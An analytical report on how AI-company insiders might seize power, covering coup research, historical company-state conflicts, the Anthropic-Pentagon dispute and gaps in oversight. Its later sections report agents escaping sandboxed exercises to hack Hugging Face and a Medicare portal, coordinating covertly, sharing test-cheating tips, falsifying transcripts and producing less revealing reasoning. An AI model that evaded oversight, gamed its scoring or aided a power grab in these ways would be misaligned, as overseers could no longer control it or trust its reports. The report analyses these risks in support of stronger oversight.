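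## Coup research and state-company conflicts: the missing coercive force

Anyone who takes over a government needs some of its soldiers and police to help and most of the others not to interfere. No frontier AI company commands anything stronger than private guards, so force is the asset its insiders most clearly lack. How much this matters depends on how much force a takeover needs, and coup researchers have found that it can be surprisingly little.

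### How soldiers choose a side

The political scientist Naunihal Singh interviewed people who had taken part in coup attempts in Ghana and compared their accounts with data from around the world. In his 2014 book *Seizing Power*, he argued that a coup is more a coordination problem than a battle. Most soldiers have some preference about who governs, but they care more about being on the winning side and not having to shoot their colleagues, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

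An invented example shows how this can help the plotters. Suppose that being on the winning side is worth 10 to a soldier, the losing side is worth 0, and siding with the government is worth an extra 2 because he prefers the government. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability p, joining it is worth 10p and resisting it is worth 10(1 − p) + 2. Joining is better whenever p is above 0.6, so he will join a coup he opposes if he thinks it is likely enough to succeed. Each soldier who joins makes success look more likely to the others.

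Plotters therefore try to convince the army that they have already won, which Singh thinks is why they so often head first for the radio station. Even a strong force can lose if it fails to convince the army. In August 1991 the Soviet defense minister and the head of the KGB tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. But the plotters looked nervous at their press conference, the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank, and the coup collapsed within three days.

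On this theory, a social platform would be more useful in a coup than it first appears. During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, plotters seized the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call and told people to go out into the streets. Someone who controlled the platforms might have been able to block his message, or spread a false report that the army had changed sides. But soldiers can also communicate through the army's own radios and commanders, and a coup still needs some of them to act first. In January 2019, a few soldiers in Gabon announced a coup on national radio, but no other unit joined them and it was over within hours.

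### What the coup data can tell us

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, who compiled one of the standard datasets, counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010. Of these, 227 succeeded, meaning the plotters held power for at least seven days. Singh found that attempts by top commanders succeeded about two-thirds of the time, while those by the lowest ranks mostly failed. This fits his theory, because soldiers are more likely to believe that a general will win.

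There are good reasons to think the one-in-two success rate for coups doesn't apply to an AI company. The data exclude plots that fall apart before anyone acts. Coups are also far more common in poor countries than in rich ones. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by the military or other elites inside the state, so an attempt by a company alone wouldn't qualify, because its chief executive is outside the state.

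Forethought claims, based on the history of coups, that a few battalions can be enough for a coup if they can prevent other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has between several hundred and a thousand soldiers. Three battalions of 800 would be 2,400 people, or about 0.2% of the 1.3 million or so on active duty in the US armed forces. Keeping the other 99.8% from intervening is the difficult part. Forethought thinks coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

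The rest of the army might be less likely to stand aside for robots than for soldiers. Troops hesitate in a coup partly because they don't want to kill fellow soldiers, and they would probably be less reluctant to destroy a company's machines. But robots wouldn't lose their nerve or desert, so a robot force might be able to win with less cooperation from everyone else.

### Four routes to military force

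Forethought describes four ways AI could supply the missing soldiers. The simplest is a flawed command structure, in which an army deploys autonomous weapons that put one person's orders above the law. Forethought's example is an army that buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. This would help a president or a general, but a chief executive isn't in the chain of command and would gain nothing from robots that obeyed the president.

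An AI company insider would need a secret loyalty to pass from the company's internal models into the weapons. A company with a large technical lead might become both the main supplier of military AI and the only organization able to check it.

Hacking is the other route that depends on weapons the army already has. A group whose AI was much better than anyone else's at finding software flaws might break into many systems at once, disabling some and taking over others. AI's skill at this already worries governments. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because of its skill at finding and fixing vulnerabilities, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

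All three routes require an army with large numbers of weapons that can act without people, and no army has that yet. In 2023 the Pentagon announced a program called Replicator, which was supposed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but fielded hundreds. Ukraine has gone further under the pressure of war. In December 2024 one of its brigades attacked Russian positions with ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely, and soldiers had to arm, transport and repair them. Hackers who took over today's drones could do a lot of damage, but they couldn't use them to hold a capital city for a week.

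American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the secretary of war can rewrite the directive. The limits on using these weapons are therefore mostly technical and practical, and they could weaken quickly.

A rapid secret build-out, the automated-factory scenario Davidson described, is the only one of the four routes that doesn't need the army to automate first. The insider would need factories with almost no workers, since workers could report the project, as well as explosives, motors, sensors and somewhere to test the weapons. SpaceX probably comes closest, since it already makes rockets in large factories, but thousands of people work in them. Tesla has only just started producing the robots that might one day replace such workers.

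### Company partnerships with the military

AI companies have begun working on military equipment, but they have not acquired any forces of their own. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would work with the weapons maker Anduril on defenses against drones, and in May 2025 Meta agreed to work with Anduril on headsets for soldiers. The military owns the equipment it buys and decides who uses it.

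Musk also has a new advisory role in Project Meridian, which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set up on September 30, 2026, to recommend technologies that would preserve America's military advantage. Musk leads it with Anduril's founder Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and all three work under Michael. Three watchdog groups sued over the project's secrecy, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). On November 23 Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve the project's records. The Pentagon had already promised to do so, but she thought this amounted to asking for trust without verification, as Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reported. Musk may be able to influence which weapons the Pentagon buys, possibly including some from his own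 companies, but he can't order anyone to use them.

### The East India Company

One company did have an army large enough to conquer states. The English East India Company began in 1600 as a group of merchants whose royal charter gave them a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Over time, the Crown allowed it to raise troops and wage war. At Plassey in 1757, its roughly 3,000 soldiers defeated the nawab of Bengal's army of about 50,000. They won because the company had conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders, who kept a large part of the army out of the fighting. As at Plassey, a small force may be enough when others stand aside.

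In 1765 the East India Company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and the revenue paid for more soldiers. By 1803 it had about 260,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, and its army was about twice the size of Britain's. The company, which had shareholders and a head office in London, governed much of India for several decades.

The company never used this army against the British state, which took away its powers step by step. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, after it nearly went bankrupt and asked for a loan. In 1784 a government board took over supervision of its political affairs, and by 1833 the company had lost its trading rights. In 1857 much of its Bengal army mutinied, and the following year Parliament transferred the company's territories and troops to the Crown. The company responded with a petition drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of its senior officials.

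The East India Company had a huge army but could not have used it against London. The soldiers were months away by sea, their officers were British subjects, and the directors lived where the government could arrest them. The mutiny also showed that the company couldn't be sure of its soldiers even in India. No AI company has anything like the legal permission that made this army possible, and the East India Company took about 150 years to get from its charter to Plassey.

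A more recent case is the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. In June 2023 its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, seized an army headquarters in Rostov without a fight and sent a column toward Moscow. Most Russian units neither joined him nor stopped him. He gave up within a day, and two months later he died in a plane crash. Wagner got much further than expected for a force its size, as Singh's theory might predict, but the state had armed and paid it. An AI company has no obvious business reason to acquire tanks, so trying to get them would draw scrutiny.

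### Yukos and Ant Group

Wealthy owners without an army have done badly when a determined government turned on them. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and controlled Yukos, one of its largest oil companies. He funded opposition parties. In October 2003 armed officers arrested him aboard his plane. The government then claimed billions of dollars in back taxes and auctioned the company's main oil fields, which the state oil company Rosneft soon acquired. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an international tribunal awarded Yukos's former majority shareholders $50 billion, which Russia refused to pay.

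Jack Ma kept his freedom but lost control of Ant Group, whose payment app Alipay had about a billion users. In October 2020 he publicly criticized Chinese financial regulators. Less than two weeks later, the authorities halted Ant's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. Ma gave up control in 2023, when his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6%. Ant also paid a fine of nearly $1 billion.

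Both men had money, and Ant had the kind of distribution that AI companies have. Neither asset could stop a police officer or a regulator. But Russia and China have weak courts, and neither man was trying to take over the state, so we can't infer from these cases how an American company would fare against its own government. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a better test.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

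In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was to run for two years. Its usage policy for the military allowed work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

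That fall, the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Dario Amodei told Michael that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

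On February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at a meeting with Amodei. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

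Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies that needed time up to six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have covered Amazon and Google, which are military contractors and rent Anthropic much of its computing power. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies began to remove Claude within days.

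The Pentagon had other suppliers. According to Lawfare, xAI quickly agreed to supply Grok without restrictions. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems the day after Anthropic's blacklisting and said its red lines were similar to Anthropic's. But its limit on autonomous weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so Hegseth could loosen it by changing the policy. The military also kept using Claude for a while after the talks collapsed, to support American operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker.

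### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two laws at once, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
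| Decision | Unlawful (August 27) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25) |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract dispute |
| Status in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

The government's written case consisted mainly of a four-page memo by Michael. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. Anthropic replied with evidence, which nobody rebutted, that it can't access, alter or shut down the copy of a model it has delivered to the Pentagon. It can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it couldn't trust the company.

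Lin didn't believe that officials had feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." She concluded that they had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing them. She struck down the designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

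The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of "vital AI technology" during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld that designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and the majority held that this counts as manipulating the product even if the company means well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared"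 that Anthropic might change Claude's design so that it wouldn't do work the Pentagon considered authorized. Katsas also worried that a heavily restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

This is compatible with the evidence in Lin's court, because a company that can't alter a delivered model still decides how to train the next one. The judges in Washington wrote that they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions. But the two courts reached opposite results on free speech in the same dispute.

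Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, since it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. The National Law Review adds that the ruling could apply to any company able to push out software updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Nearly every company that sells AI fits that description.

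On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in the government's favor in three major cases since 2018. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on television that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

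### Punishing a supplier and depending on it

The government hurt Anthropic within days, using only its power as a customer and regulator. Anthropic estimates it lost billions of dollars in business. The export controls that officials used against Fable in June also made Anthropic block access to its Mythos 5 model. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* called this use of export rules legally dubious because it stopped Americans from using an American product at home.

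But Anthropic did far better than Yukos or Ant. Nobody arrested its founders or forced them to give up control, and it went on to hold the largest stock market listing in history. This was partly because of Lin's ruling and partly because the government still wanted what the company made. In April, while government lawyers were defending the blacklisting, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos.

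The Pentagon's fear of a supplier that can change its product was reasonable in general, even if the evidence against Anthropic was thin. But Anthropic could only refuse to supply a model for certain uses, and it had no power to command soldiers. Even the refusal did the Pentagon fairly little harm, because xAI and OpenAI were ready to take Anthropic's place. A company years ahead of its rivals would be much harder to replace, and the government might then feel it had to accept the company's terms or take it over.

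The designation also applied to a company that had openly stated limits on how its AI could be used. An insider who wanted to plant a secret loyalty in military AI would have good reason to avoid such a dispute, and would accept "all lawful uses", deliver on time and publicly support the military. Excluding suppliers that argue over contract terms would not stop him, and might improve his chances of winning the contract.

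Forethought wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do, so that a president or general can't use it to seize power. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives suppliers a reason to leave such refusals out unless the Pentagon asks for them. But if suppliers choose the refusals, a company's executives decide which orders the military's AI will follow.

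## The record of oversight: how far scrutiny offsets the assets

Insiders who have no soldiers would need time to deceive or win over people who do, and somebody might discover the plot in the meantime. Many people watch a large AI company, but few are looking for a power grab, and most see only part of what the company does.

| Watcher | What it can see | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
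| Directors | Budgets, major decisions and whatever they ask for | What executives leave out |
| Auditors | Payments, contracts and financial controls | What each chip is doing |
| Securities regulators | Public filings, and internal records once they investigate | Problems that don't affect investors |
| Competition and consumer agencies | Documents and testimony they demand | Anything they don't know to ask about |
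| Outside evaluators | Models and records the company shares | Everything else |
| Journalists | What sources, court files and public traces reveal | Projects nobody talks about |
| Cloud suppliers | How many machines a customer uses, and when | Usually, what the machines are doing |
| Staff | Their own projects and some of their colleagues' | Projects they have no permission to open |

Staff see the most of what happens inside a company, and most other overseers depend on what staff tell them. Journalists need sources, directors and auditors need honest answers, and a regulator usually has to hear of a problem before it can demand documents about it.

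### How long the 2026 agent incidents went unnoticed

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly took unauthorized actions on other organizations' computers. These incidents are a fair test of how quickly people notice when a company's models do something they shouldn't, although they were not power grabs and there is no evidence that an executive ordered any of them.

The most serious incident was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was giving its agents hacking exercises, which each agent was supposed to solve alone and without internet access. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages in a software store OpenAI had set up for them, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seem to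 have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the exercises.

The timeline in OpenAI's technical report includes several missed chances to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face. Around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty traced it to the agents but decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the software store, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They shut it down, but the managers in charge of incident response didn't realize how much the agents were communicating. Tests resumed on July 7, and the break-in took place between July 11 and July 13.

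Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff didn't realize that the attackers were probably their own agents until July 20, when, after another alarm, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. That was a week after the attack ended and 55 days after the first sighting of the message board.

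A break-in at Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, took longer to discover. On June 18, US time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved nonpublic data, though OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI's staff found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led them to search billions of past runs. They had recorded it by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, but didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, twelve weeks after the breach. They emailed a public address for security tips, and nobody read the message for a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

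At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he also apologized and supported mandatory reporting of such breaches.

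OpenAI's agents also used a largely dormant German programming wiki to trade tips on cheating in tests. They made more than 15,000 edits, and about half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The edits began on May 24, and a moderator noticed them in June. According to SiliconANGLE, visitors from OpenAI's network looked at the site on June 21, and the edits stopped the next day. This suggests somebody at OpenAI knew, but the company said nothing publicly for more than two months, until Reuters reported the story. In *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees to keep quiet.

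Anthropic's staff were also slow to discover incidents. One of the company's test models submitted a visa application to the US State Department in May and 19 more in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Anthropic didn't discover the incidents until late September, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

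A careful insider might stay hidden for longer than these agents did. The agents crashed a server, and one of their victims was a technology company with its own detection software. A secret project that stayed inside the company would have no victim to complain. On June 27 the staff on duty made an ordinary error of judgment and let the agents continue. A chief executive could get the same result by telling staff that he knew about the project and that it was confidential.

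A plotter who used AI agents would leave records. OpenAI's staff found the Medicare breach in old logs, and they are now checking tests back to November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI has warned more than 100 organizations so far. A company that uses AI to read its logs can investigate its past far more thoroughly than people could. But somebody has to order the search, and the logs have to be accurate. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to make it look as if they had run a different command.

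### Investigators who arrive afterwards

OpenAI let outside evaluators in after the Hugging Face attack, but on its own terms. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at its offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove nonpublic information from their text. The review did not cover the agents' earlier misbehavior in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's handling of the affair. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that in some drafting decisions it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting researchers in again.

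OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the researchers back twice when they asked for more. METR was grateful but wants future investigators to have much deeper access. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data. Access to the training data would also help auditors look for a secret loyalty, since they have had the most success there.

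OpenAI's directors were also involved. In its first statement (OpenAI, 2026), the company assigned the Safety and Security Committee to oversee the internal review. But the committee's oversight could begin only after employees had found something to review.

Government agencies can compel answers. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies in the summer and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported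 that Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and in October eight state attorneys general sued the company.

The FTC's inquiry is about harm to consumers, and the agency had not announced any violations when *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) was published. In 2024 the agency also studied whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, harmed competition. Investigators with subpoenas might come across evidence of a plot while looking for something else, but they would be less useful against an insider who had the president's support, because the president chooses the FTC's chairman. The current chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

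### Lawful cover

Five outsiders with a stolen model would escape nearly all of this scrutiny, and reporters would not know about them. But unlike an AI company, they would have no innocent explanation for using a lot of computing power.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud suppliers report foreign customers who train AI models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). This would have helped to find foreign outsiders but not American ones. At the time, developers of the most powerful models also had to send the department their safety test results, under an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

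Being a lawful business can protect a company even after it is caught. Hugging Face reported the July attack to law enforcement before anyone knew who was behind it. OpenAI then explained that its agents had acted on their own during a routine test, and METR's findings supported this. OpenAI has faced subpoenas, lawsuits and a hostile parliamentary committee, but it is still in business. If five unknown people with rented computers had offered the same explanation, the police would probably have arrested them and seized the computers.

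### What the law required by December 2026

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the main AI laws in January 2026. The table combines its findings with later dates and Nolan's account of the EU's reporting deadlines.

| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Yes, since January 2026 | Registration since November 2026, the rest from January 1, 2027 |
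| Models used only inside the company | Disputed | Covered | Covered |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or two for the worst | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Under a separate EU directive | For staff who handle the gravest risks | None in the act |

Models used only inside a company matter most here, because an insider could misuse one without releasing it. An experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

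The European Commission has the strongest powers on paper. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a general-purpose model itself, order changes and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. But lawyers disagree on whether the act covers models that never leave the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out the arguments on both sides. The act applies to companies that put an AI system into service for their own use, and to systems whose output people use in the EU. However, it exempts testing before a product reaches the market, and systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper consider the research exemption narrow, but a company could describe much of its internal work as research.

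California's and New York's laws explicitly cover internal use. Large developers must assess whether it could lead to a catastrophe and send the state a confidential summary every three months. But the summaries don't include the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. Regulators would therefore rely on information from the executives they might need to investigate. By contrast, as Kwon and Casper point out, federal inspectors work on site at nuclear plants.

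Lawmakers wrote these rules to address accidents and runaway models, not a chief executive trying to seize power. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, models that evade their developer's control, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. An executive who personally directed a model to help him seize power might fall outside it. Even the agent incidents may not have been serious enough for the laws to apply. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the US transparency laws wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face or the messages on the wiki.

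The wiki incident offers some evidence that legal duties make a difference. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the incident, though it wouldn't say when. In the United States, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer. UA.News noted that the White House's October demand for incident reports came with no stated penalties or way of monitoring compliance.

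California's whistleblower rule protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. A data center engineer who noticed a strange project might not qualify, though the state's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports a suspected crime to the authorities. Since January 2025, Illinois's general whistleblower law has protected employees who report a substantial danger to public health or safety. Outside audits are the weakest part of this system. California and New York don't require them, and the auditors in the White House accord depend on a voluntary promise.

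Stix and colleagues suggested that companies fill some of these gaps themselves with a board to oversee internal use, a technical team to monitor it, and rules on which employees can use which models. They also wanted companies to tell government officials with security clearances what their internal models can do. A chief executive could weaken a board he appointed, but would find it harder to explain why officials had stopped receiving information they expected.

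### Dissent among staff

Employees of AI companies are willing to disagree with their employers in public. OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023, and in July 2026 AI workers argued about the pace of development in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Dario Amodei also argued that the industry should slow down, though the letter may not be what persuaded him.

A letter like this suggests that many employees care about the risks, but it concerns a policy that everybody in the industry can see. To expose a plot, someone has to know about it, recognize it as a plot and be willing to risk their career by speaking up alone. The employees who talked to Reuters about the wiki are a closer comparison. They spoke anonymously, and only after weeks of silence.

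### The chance that a secret survives

If each of n participants in a plot has a probability p of revealing it, and their decisions are independent, the probability that nobody does is (1 − p)^n. For p = 2%:

10 people: 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82, or 82%

200 people: 0.98^200 ≈ 0.02, or 2%

If each participant has a 2% chance of revealing the secret, a group of about 34 has even odds of keeping it. The 2% is an illustration, and it needs to cover a stated period. If the chance is 2% per year, ten people have a 36% chance of keeping the secret for five years.

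The assumption of independence is doubtful because participants hear the same explanations and fear the same boss. Suppose the cover story has a 50% chance of fooling everyone, and if it fails, each person has a 4% chance of revealing the plot. The average chance per person is still 2%, but the plot now has at least a 50% chance of staying secret however many people are involved, instead of a chance that falls toward zero as the group grows.

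| Participants | Secret survives if decisions are independent | Secret survives if everyone hears the same cover story |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 91% |
| 10 | 82% | 83% |
| 50 | 36% | 56% |
| 200 | 2% | 50% |

A large workforce is therefore a much weaker safeguard if a single lie can deceive everyone in it. A plotter would also choose loyal people, which lowers the 2%. But the calculation leaves out the thousands of uninvolved colleagues at an AI company who might notice something odd. Someone who reveals a plot also has to be believed early enough for others to stop it.

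Replacing staff with AI would make a plot much easier to keep secret. If a plot needs 200 workers and AI can do the work of 190, only ten people could expose it, and the chance of keeping the secret rises from 2% to 82%, provided that the AI never reports anything. An AI that did report crimes would help, but less than 190 people would, because copies of the same model are likely to make the same decision in the same situation. Together, the copies are more like one additional witness. If that witness had a 30% chance of reporting the plot, the chance of keeping the secret would be 0.82 × 0.70, or about 57%.

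Current models don't look like dependable witnesses. METR found agents that recognized the attack on Hugging Face as outside their assigned task and joined in anyway. Investigators can read models' written reasoning, which they can't do with human conspirators, but OpenAI's own tests found that the reasoning of its newer model, Astra, reveals substantially less about possible misbehavior. A model that did report its company's chief executive would achieve little if the report went only to people he could dismiss.
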